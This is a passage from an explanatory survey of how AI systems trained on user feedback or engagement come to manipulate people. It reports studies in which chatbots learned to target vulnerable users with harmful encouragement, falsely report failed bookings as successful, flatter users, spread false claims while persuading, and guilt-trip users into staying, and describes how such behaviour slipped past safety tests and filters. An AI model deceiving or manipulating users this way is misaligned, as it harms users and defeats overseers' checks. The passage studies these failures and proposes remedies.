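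Chai pooled labels from all its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training would do if harmful replies pleased only a few people in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. Over several rounds, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

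They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

- A user talks about an urge, for example to take drugs again, and likes being encouraged.
- A user asks for a flight booking. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will rate the chatbot well after trying it.
- A user asks a political question that gives away the user's own opinion.

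When every simulated user rated replies this way, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. It encouraged the urges, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the dangers of smoking and agreed with extreme political views.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then reduced the share of *gameable* users, meaning those who would reward harmful encouragement. The background text suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, as long as it distinguished them from the others in some way. The timer agent similarly learned to show the countdown only to newcomers.

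#### Filters and safety data

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training, which reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped more, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder for a filter or a user to recognise as a problem. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

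Standard safety tests didn't reveal the damage. The retrained chatbots scored about the same as the original on most tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the facts. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't differ at all. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but most of the harmful behaviour remained, so a developer relying on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

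The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the rules by which those users rewarded harm. They admit that the smoking setting is unrealistic. The study shows that if a small group of users rewards harmful replies and their messages set them apart, a chatbot can learn to identify them through ordinary training. It doesn't show how many such users a real chatbot has. The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot for results up to ten turns later, and the harm didn't increase. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence of what a chatbot that plans ahead would do.

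### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

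In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had found such ratings useful before, since a thumbs-down usually indicates a problem. But users can also favour agreeable replies, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

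frank: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the frank reply when w is below one third and flattery when w is above it, even though the users and the main reward are the same in both cases.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. These included the use of the ratings and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no experiment that separated their effects.

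Automated evaluations before the release found no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update because of the positive user data, although the model had learned to please users and the release process included no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems even when user data looked good. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

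This episode is the clearest public case of a developer linking user ratings to worse behaviour in a deployed chatbot. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance as areas of risk, but it didn't report how many people the update affected or whether anyone was harmed.

### Training a chatbot to change opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, directly rewarded persuasion, which thumbs-up ratings reward only indirectly. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after the conversation.

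The researchers built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

This selection raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for open models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation. The small model Llama-3.1-8B went from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Selection added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models of the time, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

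Along with this gain, the share of the open models' factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. A developer's updates could have larger effects of the same kind. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether user feedback played a part.

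The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to help, since a model that the researchers told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that made more claims got more of them wrong, and a reward for persuasion didn't penalize those errors. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which suggests that personal data mattered less than many people had feared, at least in politics.

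Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. But the researchers paid participants and asked them to discuss politics, and doubt that many people would otherwise sit through long, fact-heavy arguments with a chatbot. The experiments measured changes of opinion and factual errors but not votes, and a change of opinion isn't harmful in itself.

### Training a chatbot to sell

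El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience, taking on 20 personalities. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, the audience chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the chosen one. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

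El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows some of the results for the second version. A 50% win rate against the untrained model would mean that training had brought no improvement.

| Task and model | Contests won | Type of problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misdescribed product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
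| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. It made these errors even though it was instructed to stay truthful.

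Problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both versions of the training method, though most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Both exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the method. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

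In El and Zou's one check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what the model learned from simulated buyers also worked on people. El and Zou didn't test whether people believed false claims or bought anything because of them.

### Companions that delay a goodbye

Chai's label for continued conversation gives a low score to whatever the chatbot wrote just before a user left. Training on such a label would favour replies that make leaving harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when users say goodbye. In the conversations they examined from three earlier chatbots, 12% to 23% of users said goodbye instead of just closing the window, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

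The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read each final reply and marked it as manipulative if it used one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
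|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one that sold no premium extras.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies exploit goodbyes to keep people on their apps. The audit is consistent with this, but it can't show what caused the replies. They could come from engagement training, a written instruction, or imitation of dramatic farewells in fiction. Chai, which had published a method for rewarding longer conversations, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five.

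The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After a polite farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed 16 seconds. When the companion instead wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The other tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

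Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages in every group, and enjoyment explained none. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one tried to reassure a chatbot that had said it feared being alone. If an agent were rewarded for messages, all of these replies would increase its reward.

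In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. A company that measured return visits might therefore drop the crudest tactics. The measured harm is small, about a minute of someone's time against their stated wish. The experiment didn't follow daily users, for whom the effect could accumulate or wear off.

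### Adverts beside the answer

Advertising gives companies that run general-purpose chatbots a commercial reason to influence what people buy. OpenAI began showing adverts to some American users of ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the advertising business was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

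OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and shows adverts separately, labelled as sponsored. It chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user has reacted to before. When the test began, it excluded users it believed to be under 18 and conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

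ChatGPT uses one system to write answers and another to select adverts. In the second, a specially trained language model reads the conversation and proposes adverts (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). Advertisers then compete in an auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). This system resembles the agents that pick adverts on other websites, except that its state includes what people tell a chatbot.

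This separation removes the most direct incentive, since an advertiser's payment doesn't enter the reward for the answer. A weaker incentive remains, because a company that sells adverts earns more when people use its chatbot more. Software can't observe which answer is "most helpful", so the company has to estimate it from other signals, which in 2025 included the thumbs-up. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures.

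### Adverts inside the answer

Other designs put the advert in the reply itself. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes raising the probability of tokens related to a sponsor's product while the chatbot is writing, so that the product becomes a natural part of the answer. The paper presents this as a way to pay for free access.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how well a chatbot can promote products this way (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine and others talked to one of five leading chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

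Afterwards, people could name the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows how many of those books were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
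| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20%. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which labels didn't significantly reduce. Hiding the intent reduced the chatbot's success by a third, but it still did far better than the search engine.

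The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse than the others on average. People who had been persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it. The experiment therefore measured how many choices a chatbot can redirect, and found only slight signs that people regretted those choices.

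Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with instructions that gently favoured a sponsor, and most recommended the sponsored flight even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. However, a user who doesn't suspect bias has no reason to ask for one. The test also didn't involve real customers buying tickets.

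The models in these two experiments followed written instructions and had not been trained on sales. A company that also rewarded its chatbot for purchases could expect it to find more effective sales tactics than those in its instructions, as El and Zou's models did.

### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before releasing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results for Gemini 3 Pro. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements.

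A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The others talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one group. For the other group, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or make up information. They recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they would act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus.

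The test measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate and how well it succeeds. To measure how often it tries, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave only the goal.

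More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. One version used the manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other, but their results didn't differ significantly. On investments, the manipulative version did better on one of four measures. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening the view people already leaned towards. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

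A developer who counted only manipulative phrases would therefore misjudge a model's influence, while counting only changed minds would miss failed attempts. The 8.8% figure comes from a test in which Gemini always had a hidden goal, so it isn't an estimate of how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use. The test also doesn't cover what happens when a developer keeps training a model on users' reactions after release, which is how the GPT-4o problem arose.

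The studies used invented funds, supplements and charities, and small bonuses, because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. They can show that a model is able to change what people do with a few dollars. Finding out whether deployed chatbots lead people to lose money or harm their health would require records of actual use, together with the instructions and rewards behind each reply. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit these systems without access to such information.

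## When influence counts as manipulation

Google DeepMind's researchers counted a reply as manipulative if it used one of eight tactics, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. This list is enough for a test, but it doesn't explain what the tactics have in common. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed general definitions, but most are based on one person influencing another and need some adapting to apply to software that learns its own tactics.

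Three cases show where the definitions differ:

- The news site's agent has learned to show its countdown clock only to first-time visitors, who respond to it. The clock is honest, because the offer really ends when it reaches zero.
- A video app uses a bandit algorithm to decide when to notify each user. For one woman it has settled on 11.40 pm, when she is tired and almost always opens the app.
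- A man who wants to exercise more asks his fitness tracker to remind him. The tracker tries different times and keeps the ones after which he goes for a run.

All three agents could run the same algorithm, with a reward of 1 whenever the user does what the message suggests.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion means openly offering someone arguments or incentives. Coercion, which they define more strictly than Burr and colleagues do, means leaving someone no acceptable alternative. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening and can take it into account, which they can't do when the influence is hidden.

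Suppose you love martinis but have decided to cut down. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you but not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. Other friends, who know that you worry about your weight, secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. These friends are manipulating you, even though you end up doing what you think best. On this account, manipulation needn't lead to a worse decision.

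The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what has to be hidden for an influence to count as manipulation. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that an influence is hidden if it violates the reasonable assumptions people rely on about why things are as they are. Smokers assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, smokers would rightly feel manipulated.

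Susser and colleagues judge practices because we often can't find out whether a particular person was manipulated. A practice is manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. Such practices are hidden, exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and target individuals. Only the first feature is strictly necessary, but Susser and colleagues expect closer targeting to make a practice more effective.

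One of their examples resembles the late-night notification. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app told them they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues don't consider this manipulative, since drivers can see the pressure and Uber didn't tailor it much to each driver. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for moments when a driver was desperate, for instance because bills were due. Unlike the runner, who knows why his reminder arrives, the woman who gets a notification at 11.40 pm probably assumes that something new has appeared, not that the app has found the hour when she gives in. A newcomer to the news site can see the clock but probably assumes that everyone else sees it too.

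These verdicts depend on what users expect. If everyone assumed that apps time their messages this way, the timing would no longer count as hidden, but it might work just as well.

### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice", whether or not the influence is hidden. He objects to such influence because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and because the resulting choices may serve the manipulator instead of the person choosing.

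Much depends on the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition. Sunstein accepts that manipulation can be justified, for example to rescue a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if tricking the kidnapper is justified, then the trick apparently engaged his reflection as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. Sunstein's *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to other critics, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it is justified. That separation would answer the objection only if we can say how much reflection is enough without first deciding what is justified.

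On this account, telling newcomers why they see the clock wouldn't fully excuse it, because it would still hurry them. But a real deadline is also a relevant fact, so the clock is manipulative only to a degree. The notification is a clearer case, since the app times it for the hour when the woman reflects least. The exercise reminder is a buzz on the wrist, which doesn't prompt much reflection either, so it avoids being manipulative only if we count the thought the man gave it when he set it up.

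Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, has since offered a new definition for the digital age. Susser and colleagues were responding to the earlier one.

### Careless influence

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The tactic is obvious but still seems manipulative. Companion chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye use much the same tactic.

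Susser and colleagues don't accept such examples. They would say that the father coerced his daughter if she couldn't resist the pressure, and that she acted on a bad reason if she could. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman take a middle position in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). They treat covertness as a good sign of manipulation but warn that it fails in cases like guilt trips.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car buyer who sees through a salesman's flattery has prevented the manipulation. This suggests that victims are partly at fault when they don't notice, and it may encourage governments to educate users when they should be restraining companies. Judging practices instead of individual cases avoids much of this problem, though it doesn't settle the dispute about guilt trips.

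Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do it. We can test for this by asking whether the manipulator would still have used the method if it had revealed no such reasons. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace. Its reminders are manipulative if the company sends them to increase use no matter what, but not if it sends them to show users that they have a reason to meditate.

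This definition fits learning agents well, because a reward for sign-ups or app opens is the same whether or not the user saw a good reason to act. The timer and the notification are therefore both manipulative. The exercise reminder could be too, if the tracker chooses reminders only by whether they get the man running. Klenk accepts that the definition also covers a lot of ordinary selling, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But this means a regulator can't decide whether to stop a practice just by establishing that it is manipulative.

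### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a single definition. They identify four elements that a definition could use and ask how one would check for each:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the system's reward in training. An agent may never learn to act on an incentive, however, and a system with random settings could, very rarely, behave manipulatively without one.
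- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
- **Harm:** the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone has to decide what "otherwise" means, which for a feed could be a random one, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all.

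Carroll and colleagues think that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They also explain why intentional influence isn't always manipulative. For example, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

The table applies each account to the three cases, leaving intent aside for the moment.

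| Account | Countdown clock for newcomers | Notification at 11.40 pm | Requested exercise reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulative if newcomers assume everyone sees it | Manipulative if the user can't tell why it comes then | Not manipulative |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Somewhat manipulative | More clearly manipulative | Not manipulative, if earlier reflection counts |
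| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Depends on why the designers chose it |
| Four elements (Carroll and colleagues) | Incentive, partly covert, harmful to those who regret signing up | Incentive, partly covert, harmful if she loses sleep she wanted | Incentive, but open and probably harmless |

### What a learned nudge does to autonomy

In most of these accounts, manipulation is objectionable because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own choices. Burr and colleagues describe two views of what autonomy requires.

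Harry Frankfurt first argued in 1971 that people have desires about what to do and higher-order desires about which of those desires should move them. On his view, you act autonomously when the two agree. Nudges tend to work on automatic responses, so they can lead you to act without checking whether you want to be moved by the desire behind the action. A learning agent can also find out which nudges work on you in particular.

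The woman with the video app wants to watch one more clip, but she would rather act on her wish to sleep. The notification strengthens her desire to keep watching, while the exercise reminder strengthens a desire its user endorses. The clock could do either, depending on the newcomer. The agent records the same sign-up from someone who has meant to subscribe for months and is glad of the push as from someone who resents having been rushed.

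An agent could also make someone's desires coherent by changing the higher-order ones. If the woman stopped caring about sleep after months of late nights, her desires would be coherent again, and a test of coherence alone would not detect a problem.

Relational views, such as Catriona Mackenzie's (2008), also consider a person's circumstances and the real opportunities these provide. A nudge removes no options, but it can make some very unlikely to be chosen, and newcomers to the news site never see the plain offer. But a nudge can also increase people's autonomy by pointing out options they didn't know they had. An agent could do this by learning which readers qualify for a student rate and telling them about it, though it might learn not to tell them if its reward were immediate revenue.

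Susser and colleagues also start from a relational view. They expect autonomous people to be able to roughly explain why they acted and to stand by that explanation, but not to reason perfectly. If a newcomer were asked why she subscribed, she might say that the offer was about to end, but she couldn't add that the site showed her the countdown clock because people like her tend to hurry.

For this reason, they think a person can be manipulated into a choice the person would have made anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator might do it better, to illustrate that people want to make some choices themselves, whatever the result.

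### Whose intention?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. This requirement is hard to apply to any agent that learns. The news site's agent has only a few pairs of numbers, and its designers may not know that it shows the clock mainly to newcomers. If nobody intended to exploit newcomers, it seems that nobody manipulated them.

One response is to define intent without reference to a mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition that Ashton, a co-author, adapted from criminal law. A system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it. By this definition, the news site's agent intends the sign-ups, because it could have shown the plain offer, observes sign-ups, predicts from its records that the clock will bring more of them, and earns a reward for each. But it doesn't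 intend to rush anyone, because nothing in its records represents haste.

Another test, from Kenton and colleagues, is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If newcomers stopped responding to the clock, the agent would gradually stop using it. This again suggests that the agent aims to get sign-ups, but not that it aims to pressure newcomers.

Intent does help separate patterns from accidents. In its first few visits, the agent shows the clock at random. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted such exploration as manipulation would be too broad. Franklin and colleagues also use intent to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation, though the two look the same to the visitor.

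Another option is to examine incentives instead of intentions. A company can do this before it releases an agent, without interpreting what the agent has learned. But it has to consider the whole training process, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the text it imitates even if its reward doesn't favour them. Examining incentives also doesn't separate harmful influence from helpful influence, because the exercise tracker has as much incentive to influence its user as the video app does.

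Under a negligence standard, the people in charge are responsible for what they should have foreseen. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate, because pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means is enough. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several places to look for an AI system's intention, including its designers, the product, the user and, as in negligence law, the effects that somebody could have foreseen. Susser and colleagues similarly use the test of what a reasonable person should expect of a practice.

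This standard suits the countdown clock. The staff created the clock, told the agent which visitors were new, rewarded it for sign-ups and didn't check how many people later cancelled. They could have predicted the result without understanding the algorithm. Negligence is harder to establish when a chatbot invents a tactic that no one at the company has seen. After the GPT-4o episode, though, a developer would struggle to argue that flattery was unforeseeable.

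Another approach is to ignore the cause and look only at effects. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that small losses add up. An evening of scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but over time they can lose years. Measuring effects would show how many of the newcomers who signed up under the clock later cancelled. Those cancellations would show that something is wrong, but not that it was manipulation, because a bad newspaper with an honest sales page could lose just as many subscribers.

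Of these approaches, negligence seems best for assigning blame, and incentives and effects are evidence of what a company should have foreseen. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for safety whatever we say about a system's intent. Burr and colleagues discuss a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) to hold software itself accountable, meaning that people could modify or delete it without treating it as deserving punishment. Burr and colleagues note that the public might then see an agent censured while the company that runs it faces no penalty. Laws also differ on intent. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in Britain.

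### If every page is a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein point out that no way of presenting a choice is neutral. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a news site has to show its offers in some order. If every arrangement influences people, singling out the agent's may seem unfair.

A site has to arrange its options somehow, but it doesn't have to base the arrangement on each visitor's weaknesses. Susser and colleagues note that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are the same for everyone, are easy to see through and correct weaknesses instead of exploiting them. Even a truthful nudge can be questionable, however. Minnesota encouraged people to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% of residents already did, and Susser and colleagues think this may have been manipulative if the state hid its purpose.

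A related objection is that society shapes all our choices anyway, as when girls hear that they are unsuited to engineering. Susser and colleagues reply that online manipulation uses information about a particular person, and that it is usually easy to identify who benefits.

Some nudges also help people think. Burr and colleagues contrast defaults, which leave the user out of the decision, with nudges that inform people or remind them to take their time. The news site has to show newcomers something, but it could show them the plain offer or, if the same price will be back next month, a clock with a note saying so.

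### Changes that people want

People often want their preferences to change. They take up courses, music or exercise partly in the hope of coming to enjoy them. A rule against changing users' preferences would prevent an agent from helping them do this.

Ashton and Franklin therefore appeal to meta-preferences, which include how people would like their tastes to develop and what they are willing to let change them. Someone might be happy to come to love opera by going to concerts, but not because an app had quietly adjusted their playlists. On this view, the important difference between self-development and manipulation is whether the person agreed to what is changing them. They don't require manipulation to be hidden, since people can know exactly how something is changing them without having agreed to it.

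They suggest that a recommender could ask for permission before showing something likely to change the user, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show the user what it has learned, for example that they seem to like musicals from the 1970s, and let them correct it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. A platform could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

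None of this is foolproof. People may approve of a change only because it has already changed them. Major events such as a chronic illness can alter even stable meta-preferences, and Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender might learn to alter them too. Carroll and colleagues add that some wishes conflict with the platform's interests and that other wishes may be wrong to satisfy. Even so, asking would separate two of the three cases, since the man has said he wants to be someone who runs, but nobody has asked the woman whether she wants to be someone who watches videos at midnight.

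### Protecting people from influence

Shielding users can be paternalistic. If designers decide that an app's users ought to sleep, or add opposing views to a feed because they think readers ought to see them, they are substituting their judgement for the user's. Burr and colleagues cite the argument that even nudges meant to make people more thoughtful treat them as if they couldn't reason for themselves. They also note that members of minority groups may value online spaces free of hostile opinions, and that showing people opposing views may sometimes harden their beliefs, although researchers dispute how often this happens.

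Sunstein bases his main objection to manipulation on a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others but not for their own good. On this reading, a limit on manipulation restricts the company's freedom, not the user's. If the news site stopped using its clock to target people who hurry, every visitor could still subscribe.

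This answer works less well when a rule removes something that some users want. A ban on all notifications after 11 pm would protect the woman with the video app, but it would also block them for a night-shift worker who likes to hear about new videos on her break. Letting each user choose the hours would protect the woman and still let the worker get her notifications, provided the app doesn't learn to persuade users to choose later hours.

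## How to design agents that do not profit from manipulation

Limiting when an app may send notifications doesn't change its agent's reward for a visit, so training will still favour whatever brings people back within the permitted hours. Researchers have tried to change the reward itself by penalizing the agent for changing users, excluding any reward that results from such changes, or rewarding something other than engagement. Outsiders can then check how the agent behaves in practice.

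### Charging for changes in the user

In the calm-and-outrage feed, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains by hooking users who prefer calm items. Suppose the designer subtracts a one-time charge of c clicks each time a user becomes hooked. As before, an outrage item loses 0.2 clicks now and has a 0.2 chance of adding 0.4 clicks to every later item. Those extra clicks are worth 0.4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 3.6 in total, so the agent gains from the item only if:

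0.2(3.6 − c) > 0.2

A penalty above 2.6 clicks therefore makes the agent choose calm items. The penalty must be larger for an agent that gives more weight to future clicks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra clicks are worth 39.6, and the penalty would have to exceed 38.6.

To apply the penalty, the designer has to know when a user has become hooked, but a platform has data only on clicks. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such changes from ordinary records and tested it on the simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle.

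The method starts from logs of the items that earlier recommenders showed and the item each user chose. It has to assume how tastes lead to choices (the better an item suits a user, the likelier the user is to pick it), but not how tastes change. It then takes four steps:

1. A neural network learns to estimate each user's current tastes from what the user has seen and chosen so far. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so training favours estimates that predict the next choice.
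2. The network forecasts what a new recommender would do to users. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts the choice, the choice joins the user's history, and the cycle repeats.
3. The designers name some *safe shifts*, meaning changes they are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. They treat the second as a rough substitute for having no recommender.
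4. The new recommender trains on the simulated users with a reward that counts all three sets of tastes.

For a chosen item x, the reward in the last step is:

x·u + ν₁ x·u₀ + ν₂ x·u_random

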